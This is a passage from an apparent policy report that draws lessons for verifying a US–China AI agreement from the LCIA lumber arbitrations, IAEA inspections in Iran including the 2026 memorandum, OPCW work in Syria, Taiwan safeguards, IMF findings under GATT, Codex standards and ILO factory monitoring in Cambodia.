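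The LCIA does not seem to have caused the delay. In the quota case, it had a tribunal in place 37 days after the United States filed, and the timetable allowed 67. In the Ontario and Quebec case, the archive of filings shows that much of the time went to written submissions. The United States submitted its full statement of case eleven months after requesting arbitration, and the two sides were still filing briefs in November 2009. The joint economic report came the following summer.

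The kind of question also affected how long a ruling took. The first ruling was about the meaning of a few paragraphs, and neither side called witnesses. In the later ones, the tribunals had to measure how subsidies affected a market or work out why loggers were finding so many cracked trees. A dispute over how much computation went into a training run would resemble the British Columbia case more than the first ruling, so 180 days looks optimistic for an award in an AI dispute.

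### Was the arrangement a success?

*Resolving the Softwood Lumber Dispute*, a law journal article written during the early cases, called the LCIA the best mechanism so far for disputes over trade agreements, citing its efficiency, technical expertise and apolitical nature. It also concluded that the lumber dispute was "too political to be resolved by any legal regime".

The praise for efficiency fits the ruling of March 2008 but not the Ontario and Quebec case, which took three years. Even the BC Lumber Trade Council (2012), on the winning side in the British Columbia case, described the process as "lengthy and thorough". As for technical expertise, the first tribunal openly admitted that it knew little about the lumber trade.

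The claim that the process was apolitical has better support. Arbitrators from third countries ruled against each government on important points, and both governments kept using the procedure. When they disagreed about the end date of the Ontario and Quebec charges, they went back together to the tribunal that had set them, which they probably would not have done if either had thought it biased. However, the two governments were close allies with much other business to protect, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how rivals would act.

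The arbitrations did not end the quarrel. The agreement expired in October 2015, and the United States put duties on Canadian lumber again in 2017. This was a fault of the 2006 agreement more than of the institution. Under Article XIV, the tribunals could decide whether a government had kept its promises on export limits and subsidies, but not how provinces should price their trees, which the two industries had been fighting about for decades. For nine years, the governments could arbitrate disputes that might otherwise have ended the agreement, and that seems a reasonable return on US$10 million.

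### Why the LCIA did the work

The LCIA took the cases although Article XIV could not oblige it to. The likeliest reason is that the governments, though unusual parties, asked for very little beyond what it already did every week.

The LCIA's published rules were also ready for use, so when the United States filed in August 2007, the LCIA did not have to negotiate an agreement or persuade a board of governments to approve a new function. The lumber agreement changed some of the rules, but most of the changes bound the parties and the arbitrators. Where it set deadlines for the LCIA, it mostly used the phrase "shall endeavour", which required the LCIA only to try to meet them.

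The arbitrators charged LCIA rates, and the institution could recover its costs from money the governments had already set aside. The arbitrators made the decisions, so the institution ran little risk of annoying a powerful government.

These features suggest that drafters can rely on a private institution when the job is routine for it. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a government refuses to take part. In the quota case, both governments nominated arbitrators on time and the arbitrators agreed on a chairman, so the LCIA never had to use its power to fill an empty seat. If the United States or China boycotted a case about AI, the institution would have to use its power over the government's objection, which the World Bank was slow to do in the Indus dispute.

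Article XIV also did not name a substitute for the LCIA. If the institution had declined a case or closed, the governments would have had no agreed way to start an arbitration, and they had already barred themselves from the WTO and NAFTA. They could have amended the agreement, but only if the government facing the complaint agreed. Naming a second institution, or reopening the other forums if the LCIA failed to act within a set time, would have removed that risk.

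## Giving inspections to an existing inspectorate

The LCIA could start on a lumber dispute as soon as one government filed a case, but an inspectorate cannot start so easily, because its staff have to enter guarded sites in a country that may not want them there. Four things normally have to be in place first: an agreement between the states on what to check, a power in the inspectorate's constitution to do the checking, a decision by its governing board, and an agreement with the inspected state that gives inspectors access to the sites. Different people control each of these, so negotiators could agree on an AI treaty and still have no inspections.

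### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves to the IAEA

The NPT is the best-known treaty to rely on an inspectorate that is not a party to it. Article III, reproduced in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement "to be negotiated and concluded with" the IAEA. This duty falls on the states, and Article III alone does not give inspectors the right to enter a plant.

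The IAEA's power to inspect under the NPT comes from Article III.A.5 of its statute, which lets it apply safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". The agency's founders did not know there would be an NPT, but they described this power so generally that nobody needed to amend the statute for it.

An inspectorate with the power to inspect still needs a state's consent to enter its sites. The IAEA's statute does not oblige even the agency's own members to accept safeguards (IAEA 2021). A state opens its sites by concluding a safeguards agreement with the agency. In the model agreement for NPT parties, reproduced by the US research group FAS, the state undertakes to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency has a "right and obligation" to ensure that they are applied. Further documents, called subsidiary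 arrangements, cover contact points, reporting deadlines and the procedure at each plant.

Safeguards agreements were still too narrow. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea, which both had such agreements, had nuclear material or activities that they had not declared. The agency's board responded in 1997 with a model additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state chooses whether to adopt the protocol, and by July 2021, 131 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.

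The United States and China have accepted much less. The NPT recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, and they have only made voluntary offers, in which each lists some of its facilities and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. Both governments therefore know how IAEA inspectors work, but neither has had to open all its civilian plants to them. Their record under the NPT shows only that they tolerate international inspection at facilities they have chosen to list.

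The Board of Governors has the authority to carry out the agency's functions, and the director general works under the board's control. A director general who wants to take on a large new task must therefore ask the board first. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. No government has a veto, so neither the United States nor China could block a task alone.

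### How the 2015 Iran deal gave inspectors their authority

In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The most important limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons need about 90%. For fifteen years, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

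The deal also called for monitoring beyond what Iran's safeguards agreement and the additional protocol required, as Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, pointed out in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The main additions were better access to uranium mines and mills, and continuous monitoring of the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

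The deal was only political, so it could not authorise the IAEA to do anything. The IAEA got its authority from other sources over the next six months.

| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and the other participants conclude the deal | The limits and the list of monitoring measures |
| 20 July | The UN Security Council adopts Resolution 2231 | A formal request to the IAEA |
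| 25 August | The IAEA's board meets and approves the work | Authority for the agency's staff |
| 18 October | Iran notifies the agency that it will apply the additional protocol provisionally | Wider access once the main limits take effect |
| 16 January 2016 | The agency confirms that Iran has taken its first steps | The start of full monitoring and of sanctions relief |

In *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, even the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to carry out verification rather than ordering it to. The resolution only "requests" the agency's director general to act, and it "reaffirms" that Iran shall cooperate with the agency. On sanctions, by contrast, the council "decides, acting under Article 41" of the UN Charter, which binds every UN member.

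Amano did not treat the council's request as sufficient. In the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (14 August 2015), he asked the agency's board to authorise monitoring for as long as Iran's commitments lasted, provided that money was available and the work was consistent with the agency's normal practice. In the same report, he separately asked for permission to exchange information with the Joint Commission, the committee of governments that supervised the deal. An inspectorate normally reports to its own board and needs permission to share its findings with an outside committee.

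Six months is a fair estimate of how long a willing agency needs, although Iran used much of that time to dismantle equipment. The IAEA also had two advantages that an AI inspectorate would lack. Its safeguards agreement with Iran had been in force since 1974, and it was already monitoring a 2013 interim deal. The governments asked it to continue that work "until further communication", so monitoring did not lapse while the board deliberated.

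### Access to places that Iran had not declared

Regular visits to known plants do not reveal secret ones, so the 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a procedure for suspicious sites. Only the IAEA could start it, according to *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, so a government with its own intelligence had to persuade the agency to act. The agency then had to tell Iran why it was concerned, and it could accept another way of resolving the matter instead of a visit.

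If Iran and the agency had not settled the matter within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Decisions needed only five votes from the commission's eight members, so even together Iran, Russia and China could not block one. In the US–Russian plutonium agreement, by contrast, either side could block the joint commission.

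Critics of the deal objected that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. Its defenders answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. That answer is reasonable for uranium but not for AI, because an operator can stop a training run and delete its records within hours. An AI agreement that used the same voting rule would need a much shorter timetable, or equipment already in place to preserve the records.

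### What the inspectors did, and how the arrangement ended

By January 2016, Iran had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed this. Inspectors then monitored the programme with cameras, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Over the next two years, they found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small overruns in its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use.

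The arrangement broke down because a government left the deal, not because of any defect in the inspectors' mandate. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored US sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and the extra monitoring measures, and inspectors could no longer monitor the centrifuge workshops. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency halted all field work in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). The United States later joined the attacks.

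Resolution 2231 had its own enforcement procedure, known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

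That left a dispute over whether the IAEA still had a mandate under the resolution. Iran, Russia and China argued in a letter, reproduced in Caspian Post's *Iran, Russia, and China Announce End of UN Oversight on Nuclear Deal*, that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, and that the director general's reporting mandate had ended with it. But under paragraph 9 of the resolution, the ten-year expiry does not apply if the old sanctions have already returned. Whether the IAEA still had a mandate therefore depends on whether the snapback was valid, which the three governments deny.

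The three governments also relied on a board decision of December 2015. According to Iran International, they said it authorised the monitoring for up to ten years and was the only guidance the agency's staff had to follow. Their reading seems incomplete, because in the same decision the IAEA board told the director general to keep providing written updates on Iran's commitments for as long as those commitments lasted, even after the item had left its agenda, "unless the Board decides otherwise".

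The limits on enrichment were to last fifteen years, and some monitoring measures longer, but the Security Council resolution was due to expire after ten. Even if everyone had kept the deal, the agency would have spent its later years monitoring commitments without the resolution that had requested the work. Drafters should make all the instruments end on the same date or event, or state expressly what continues after one ends.

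The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued in September, still reported under Resolution 2231. In its November report (IAEA, 2025), the agency fell back on its oldest authority, the safeguards agreement that Iran had concluded under the NPT. That agreement lasts as long as Iran remains in the treaty, so nobody could argue that it had lapsed with the deal. An inspectorate loses less when a political deal collapses if it already has a permanent agreement with the state.

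The Security Council added that the deal's provisions should not set a precedent for any other state. This stops a government from arguing that the Iranian rules bind it too, but drafters can still copy the method.

### Syria, where the authority took thirteen days

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. On 14 September, the US and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, agreed in Geneva on a framework for removing Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. They gave the inspections to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), although neither the OPCW nor Syria was a party to the framework.

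The two governments' plan therefore bound neither Syria nor the OPCW, and it took three further steps to bind them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on the day of the framework and agreed to apply it at once. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a timetable for destruction and special rules for inspection. A few hours later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to comply with the OPCW's decision. The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October.

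The OPCW could act so fast because the convention already contained a suitable power and did not need to be amended. For a state that joins after the general deadline for destroying weapons, the Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the procedures for strict verification. The council used this power to require immediate access to declared sites and to any site that another member of the convention identified, unless the OPCW's director general found that member's request unwarranted. This procedure was far stronger than the one Iran accepted two years later.

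Within a month, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites that Syria had declared, and the fighting kept them from the other two. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. The weakness of these inspections was that they relied on what Syria chose to declare. Sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN held the Syrian government responsible. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let the OPCW look for what the old government had concealed, and the OPCW said there were more than 100 suspected sites. Inspectors had not found all of them earlier, despite strong rights of access, because they need to know where to go.

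The Syrian method would not transfer easily to a US–China agreement. Syria was a weak state that faced an American threat of force and depended on Russia, and both the United States and Russia wanted the plan to work. The Security Council could not impose inspections on the United States or China, since either would veto the resolution. It could endorse an arrangement that both had already accepted, and the endorsement might help persuade an inspectorate's board to take on the work.

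### Taiwan, where the inspected side is not a recognised state

Taiwan ratified the NPT in January 1970. In December 1971, after the UN had given China's seat to the People's Republic, the IAEA's board recognised the People's Republic as China's only government, and Taiwan lost its place in the agency. Taiwan had reactor projects but no prospect of concluding an ordinary safeguards agreement as a state.

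Inspections continued because they had another legal basis, a three-way safeguards agreement that Taiwan's authorities, the United States and the IAEA concluded in the same month. The United States was Taiwan's main nuclear supplier and made safeguards a condition of supply. Agreements of this type generally suspended the supplier's own right to inspect while the IAEA inspected, so the supplier could resume its inspections if the agency stopped. When Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, Congress passed a law keeping US agreements with Taiwan in force. The IAEA still applies safeguards in Taiwan, which has also accepted the measures in the additional protocol, and Beijing has not prevented this.

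Safeguards alone did not stop Taiwan from pursuing a nuclear weapon. Its scientists worked on one secretly in the 1970s and 1980s. The programme ended in 1988 when the United States, acting on information from a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, forced Taiwan to close a research reactor. As Taiwan's nuclear supplier, the United States had leverage that the inspectors lacked.

This arrangement matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced AI chips. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory would need information from Taiwan, and China would almost certainly refuse to let Taiwan join as a party. The nuclear arrangement shows that an inspectorate can work with whoever controls a site without settling whether that authority is a state. However, that arrangement needed the backing of a powerful supplier, and China might not accept a new practice even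 though it tolerates this one, which is more than fifty years old.

### The text of the 2026 US–Iran memorandum

The Iran deal, the Syrian plan and the Taiwan agreement all gave inspectors a way to get access to the sites, but the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 did not.

By then the IAEA had been shut out of Iran's main nuclear sites for a year. In June 2025 it last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and it could not establish where the material was. An attempt to restore inspections in September 2025 had already failed because of a similar ambiguity. Rafael Grossi, who succeeded Amano as director general, told the board that a new accord with Iran covered all its facilities. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the accord "does not create access", according to AFP's *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover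 'all facilities': IAEA* (2025). By November Iran had declared the accord void without taking any step to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. In June the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium and readmit inspectors (Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026)). The memorandum, which Pakistan and Qatar had mediated, followed about a week later. Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US* is a transcript of a US official reading the full text to reporters.

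In paragraph 8, the two governments "agreed to resolve" what would happen to the enriched uranium through a mechanism they would agree on later. The "minimum methodology" would be to down-blend it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". Down-blending means mixing highly enriched uranium with less enriched uranium until it is no longer suitable for a weapon. Treene, Liptak and Salem noted in *US releases official agreement with Iran* that an earlier draft lacked the words "minimum methodology", so the negotiators evidently paid attention to this sentence.

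They still left out everything that would have put an inspector on a site. No paragraph obliges Iran to admit the IAEA, names the places to visit or sets a date. None asks the agency to do the work. Other paragraphs made an early visit less likely:

- Under paragraph 9, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was until a final deal. An Iranian lawyer could argue that this included the absence of inspectors.
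- Paragraph 12 promised an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance, without giving the IAEA a place in it.
- Under paragraph 13, talks on the nuclear paragraphs would begin only once both sides had started carrying out others, on the ceasefire, the US naval blockade, shipping, oil exports and frozen funds.
- In paragraph 7, the United States undertook to end sanctions, a term the text stretched to cover resolutions of the UN Security Council and the IAEA's board. Washington has one vote among 35 on that board and could not deliver this alone.

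A comparison with the 2015 deal makes the gaps clearer.

| Instrument | 2015 deal | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the states | Numerical limits and detailed monitoring measures | A promise to agree on a mechanism |
| Power in the IAEA's statute | Article III.A.5 | The same |
| Security Council | Request to the IAEA within six days | Resolution promised only for the final deal |
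| IAEA board | Specific approval after six weeks | A demand for access that predated the memorandum |
| Access to sites | Safeguards agreement, additional protocol and a 24-day procedure | The safeguards agreement alone, which Iran was not applying at the bombed sites |

### Whether supervision includes inspection

The two governments disagreed about paragraph 8 within days. On 22 June Vice-President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to invite the inspectors back. The next day an Iranian spokesman said there had been no detailed discussions and that Iran had no plan to open the bombed facilities. Trump replied that Iran had "fully and completely agreed" to inspections, according to KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, answered that access to the damaged sites would have to wait for a final agreement and for practical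 steps to lift all sanctions.

Grossi sided with the Americans on the meaning of the text. "In order to supervise, we need to inspect," he told reporters in Tokyo on 26 June (Tastan Sevinc, 2026). He thought the first step was to reach the material, check the seals and confirm that nothing was missing. Agency staff had begun technical talks with Iran on which sites to visit and how often.

Nobody can supervise the dilution of uranium without seeing it, measuring it before and after, and knowing whether some has stayed behind. Grossi's argument is therefore convincing, but it proves only that inspectors must have access by the time the dilution starts. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum postponed the dilution until the two sides had agreed on a mechanism, and paragraph 13 postponed the talks about that mechanism, so Iran's reading was the better one on timing.

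Iran's safeguards agreement, however, already required it to admit inspectors, whatever it had promised the United States in the memorandum. Grossi relied on this in October, telling the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Gharibabadi treated access as a concession for the final deal, in effect offering the United States something that Iran was already obliged to give the agency. The memorandum made this easier because it lacked the one sentence needed to confirm that the safeguards agreement continued to apply in the meantime.

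### From the collapse in July to the end of November

The technical talks had little time to produce anything. Iran accused the United States of opening a shipping lane through the Strait of Hormuz outside Iranian control, and attacked ships that used it. US bombing resumed in July. That month, Trump said of the memorandum, "I think it's over" (The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today*, 2026). The 60-day deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August with no deal and no confirmed extension (Arab News' *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled*). Iran's foreign ministry said that negotiations on a final deal had never started (The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*).

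In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. The same month, Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and is of little use for making weapons. They visited no other site. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reported that the agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material.

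On 15 November Gharibabadi said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Three days later, Grossi told the board that the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). He asked Iran for "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

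Iran last stated its position, as far as is known, on 29 November, when Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks on the sites (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran also suspects that inspection findings would help its enemies choose targets. Savage Minds' newsletter *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* reported an Iranian accusation that Grossi had passed sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Whether or not the accusation is true, a government that expects another attack has a reason to hide what survived the last one.

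### How much of the failure was due to drafting

War and politics account for most of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. Iran had kept them away from the bombed sites for a year before the memorandum, although its safeguards agreement plainly required access. Its stated conditions also kept changing. In June it wanted a final deal and sanctions relief, in mid-November a permanent end to the war, and two weeks later a condemnation of the strikes. This behavior shows that Iran objected to more than the wording of paragraph 8. The memorandum collapsed over shipping, so better inspection clauses would have failed with it.

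Drafting probably mattered during the few weeks between the signing and the return of the fighting. The two governments were talking, the agency had staff ready, and a first visit to count the uranium might have been possible. Instead, officials spent the last week of June arguing in public about whether Iran had agreed to one. A clause such as the following would have removed most of the argument:

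> Within 14 days of signature, Iran shall admit IAEA inspectors to the sites in Annex A to verify the quantity and location of all uranium enriched above 5%. This duty does not depend on a final agreement. Iran's safeguards agreement continues to apply in full.

Iran may well have refused to sign it, and a ceasefire that saves lives sometimes requires vague wording. But a refusal would have shown the US negotiators that they had no agreement on inspection, and Vance would have had no reason to announce one. An early count would also have had lasting value even if the deal had failed soon afterwards, because the agency cannot reconstruct what happened to material during the months when nobody was watching it.

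The memorandum also made no provision for inspecting sites that had been bombed. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Buildings may be unstable or contaminated, and some of the uranium is thought to be in tunnels at Isfahan. A future text would need to settle who clears the rubble, who guarantees the inspectors' safety and what they may do first if they cannot reach everything. AI data centres could raise similar questions, since Iranian drones and missiles have hit commercial infrastructure in the Gulf during wartime.

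### Adding inspection rights for Saudi Arabia

Governments can also add to an existing safeguards agreement that they expect to be too weak. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA but has not adopted the additional protocol. Under their 2026 nuclear cooperation agreement, the United States and Saudi Arabia plan extra inspection authority for the most sensitive activities, such as enrichment. The Saudi government may accept this more easily than the full protocol, but it could also be narrower, because inspectors with authority over particular activities may not be allowed to look for undeclared ones elsewhere in the country. The agreement should state whether the extra rights belong to the IAEA or to US officials, because neither automatically gets the other's rights.

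### Signs that an inspection mandate is incomplete

- The agreement mentions the inspectorate only in a phrase such as "under the supervision of", and no sentence obliges a government to let anyone in.
- The inspectorate's director has welcomed the task, but its governing board has not voted on it.
- Access depends on a later agreement that has no deadline and no interim arrangement.
- The parties have promised something that only the inspectorate's board can grant, such as the end of one of its resolutions.
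- The right of access covers only sites that the inspected government has declared.
- The inspectorate may collect evidence but has no permission to share it with the committee that will judge compliance.
- The limits, the board's authorisation and the right of access end at different times.
- Nobody has decided what happens to existing inspection rights while negotiations continue, or if they fail.
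- No clause covers a site that is damaged or too dangerous to enter.
- Officials from the two sides give different answers when a reporter asks on what date the first inspector will arrive, and where.

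## Using outside findings, standards and monitors in trade agreements

Trade agreements often rely on a figure, a standard or a report that an outside body produces. This is simpler than using an inspectorate such as the IAEA, which has to get its people into guarded sites. The drafter still has to decide how much legal force to give the body's work.

### IMF findings that governments must accept

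The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty at the core of WTO law, generally forbids import quotas but makes an exception for a country running short of foreign currency reserves. A government that wants to protect its industries has a reason to exaggerate such a shortage, so the drafters had the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries with this problem, measure it.

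Article XV of the GATT, reproduced with its history in the WTO's *Article XV Exchange Arrangements*, requires members to consult the IMF and accept its statistics on reserves. Members must also accept the IMF's view of what counts as a serious decline in a country's reserves, a very low level of reserves, or a reasonable rate of increase. The members still make the final decision on whether the country's import restrictions are lawful.

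The IMF is not a party to GATT, and a working group noted in 1955 that the IMF's constitution contained no matching duty to consult GATT members. In an exchange of letters in September 1948, however, the IMF had agreed to cooperate. In a later discussion of customs duties, its representative told GATT members that the IMF had no mandate to help interpret their agreement.

Members have sometimes accepted the IMF's finding and still reached their own conclusion. When the United States put a 10% surcharge on imports in August 1971, the IMF found that the surcharge could be regarded as within the bounds of what was necessary, in the absence of other appropriate action. The other members of the GATT working party noted this finding and agreed that the United States was in serious difficulty, but they still considered the surcharge inappropriate.

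### India's import restrictions

In 1997 India was restricting imports in 2,714 tariff categories and proposed to lift the restrictions over seven years. The United States thought this too slow and obtained a WTO panel in November.

The WTO panel sent the IMF a list of questions in July 1998, after both governments had commented on a draft. The IMF replied that India had held US$25.1 billion in reserves in November 1997, enough to pay for about six months of imports, and that it would have considered a fall to significantly below US$16 billion serious. It also admitted that such assessments involve "a considerable degree of subjective judgment". India cited this when it proposed four other tests, all of which the panel examined.

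| Test of adequate reserves | Amount needed (US$ billion) | Did India have enough? |
|---|---|---|
| IMF: short-term debts plus foreign portfolio investment | About 16 | Yes |
| Six months of imports | 22 | Yes |
| Three months of imports, half of debt payments and a margin for late payments | Over 22 | Yes |
| Short-term debts and portfolio investment at no more than 60% of reserves | Over 27 | No |
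| Foreign assets at 40% to 70% of the currency in circulation | 16 to 28 | Above the minimum, below the desirable level |

The panel found the reserves adequate. It also quoted the annual report of India's own central bank, which had called them comfortable "by any criteria" three months before the panel began. India probably found that harder to answer than anything from the IMF.

Some questions were outside the IMF's role. Under GATT, India could have kept its restrictions if removing them would promptly bring back the shortage of reserves. India predicted that this would add US$30.6 billion of imports, but the panel answered that a rise in imports is not the same as a fall in reserves. The IMF had also recommended removing the restrictions over a relatively short period rather than at once. The panel treated this as advice on how India should comply with an adverse ruling, not as a reason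 to let the restrictions stand.

Raghavan, in *BOP, a special and differential right in WTO without substance?*, objected that the panel acknowledged the special rights of developing countries but gave effect to them only by suggesting a longer time to comply. This criticizes the panel's legal reasoning more than its use of the IMF.

The panel never decided whether the IMF's findings were binding on it. Article XV imposes the duty on "the CONTRACTING PARTIES", an old GATT term for the members acting jointly. India argued that this covered the WTO's political bodies but not its panels, while the United States said the panel had to treat the findings as conclusive. The panel avoided the question by relying on its general power to seek information from anyone.

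India complained on appeal that the panel had let the IMF decide for it. The WTO's appeal report, *India* (1999), rejected this because the panel had given the IMF's views "considerable weight" but had also assessed them critically. The appeal judges also left the meaning of Article XV open. More than fifty years after governments agreed that they "shall accept" these findings, it was still unclear whether a tribunal had to accept them. A drafter can avoid this by listing everyone who must accept the finding, including any tribunal.

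A binding finding also has to address the right question in time. In February 2026, the United States announced a 150-day import surcharge, citing its balance of payments. Shackleford (2026), in *Trump Asserts Trade Payments Problems*, expected the IMF to review the claim if the United States notified the WTO. It did, but it measured its problem mainly by the current account, which covers trade and income flows. Kanth (2026), in *US 10% tariff citing dubious BoP claim sharply questioned at WTO*, reports that China, Brazil and New Zealand asked how this met a test about reserves. WTO members finished their review in October, after the surcharge had ended on 24 July (WTO, 2026). An AI agreement should therefore define the quantity to be measured and give the outside body a deadline.

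### Standards that create a presumption

The WTO's food-safety agreement, in force since 1995, covers import rules meant to protect people, animals and plants from contamination and disease. Countries sometimes use such rules to keep out competitors, so the drafters chose outside standards as a neutral benchmark. The food standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run jointly. The standards for animal diseases come from the World Organisation for Animal Health, and those for plant pests come from the bodies of the International Plant Protection Convention.

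A government does not have to copy these standards, but its choice affects what happens if another country complains:

- If its rule conforms to the standard, the agreement presumes that the rule is lawful. The complaining country has to overcome that presumption.
- If it builds on the standard without following it fully, the rule may still be lawful but has no such protection.
- If it wants stricter protection, it needs a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment that reasonably supports the rule. Where the evidence is insufficient, it can act provisionally while it looks for more.

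The European Union tested the last option by banning beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996. Codex had standards for five of the six hormones in dispute, and the first panel thought the EU had to justify departing from those standards. The WTO's appeal judges disagreed in 1998. They held that the complaining countries had to present enough evidence of a breach before the EU had to answer. They quoted this rule again in the India case.

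The EU still lost, because its studies had not assessed the specific risk from hormone residues in meat. It kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States put extra duties on US$116.8 million worth of European goods a year. An international standard can make it expensive for a government to depart from it, but a rich government may choose to do so and accept the expense.

### Politics inside the standards bodies

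Before 1995, a government that disliked a Codex standard could ignore it. Once a standard could help decide a trade dispute, governments had much more reason to fight over its adoption. Codex rejected standards for growth hormones in 1991, but approved them by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect.

An even closer vote followed in 2012, over residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The standard passed by 69 votes to 67. The United States supported it, while the EU and China opposed it. China was worried partly because many of its people eat pig organs, such as lungs, in which residues may be higher than in muscle. An outside standard can contain assumptions that suit one country better than another, and negotiators who see only its title can easily miss them.

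Codex prefers consensus but can adopt a standard by a simple majority, and a narrow vote does not reduce the standard's legal force. In a 2002 dispute over sardine labelling, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that an international standard could count under the WTO's separate agreement on technical standards even if its makers had not adopted it by consensus.

The extra attention also had benefits. It gave more governments a reason to take part, and in 2003 the two UN agencies set up a fund to help poorer countries do so. But a mainly technical standards body, including one for AI, may become slower and more political once a treaty relies on it.

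The drafter also has to decide whether the treaty refers to the current standard or to whatever the body adopts later. The WTO agreement covers later standards automatically, so members that lose a vote in Codex can end up in a weaker legal position. The lumber agreement froze the arbitration rules as they stood on the day of signature. Freezing the standard would be safer for the United States and China but impractical for AI testing, where methods soon become outdated. A reasonable compromise is to let a new version take effect after 60 days unless one of the parties objects.

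### Factory monitoring in Cambodia

The United States limited clothing imports from many countries by quota until the end of 2004. In January 1999 it signed a textile agreement with Cambodia that offered extra quota if factory conditions "substantially" complied with Cambodian labour law and core labour standards. According to The Cambodia Daily, no earlier bilateral trade agreement had included such a clause.

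The bonus could reach 14% a year, and 18% after the two governments extended the agreement for 2002 to 2004. The US government decided how much to grant. It withheld the bonus in December 1999 because it was dissatisfied with conditions, then offered 5% if Cambodia accepted independent monitoring. The bonus for 2000 totaled 9%. Cambodia received 9% again in 2001 and 2002, 12% in 2003 and 14% in 2004, but never the maximum.

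The two governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), which normally deals with governments and does not inspect private workplaces. Kolben's *Trade, monitoring, and the ILO* calls the plan for factory-level monitoring unprecedented. The ILO accepted the plan as a separate project, which began in May 2000. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, the ILO hired and trained local inspectors and consulted a committee of government, manufacturers and unions.

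Factories could at first choose whether to take part, but the bonus went to the whole country, so a factory that mistreated its workers could still share in it. *Combining global and local forces* (Polaski 2005) credits government intervention with stopping this free-riding. The government made registration with the ILO project a condition of exporting to the United States under the quota, and coverage grew to roughly 200 factories.

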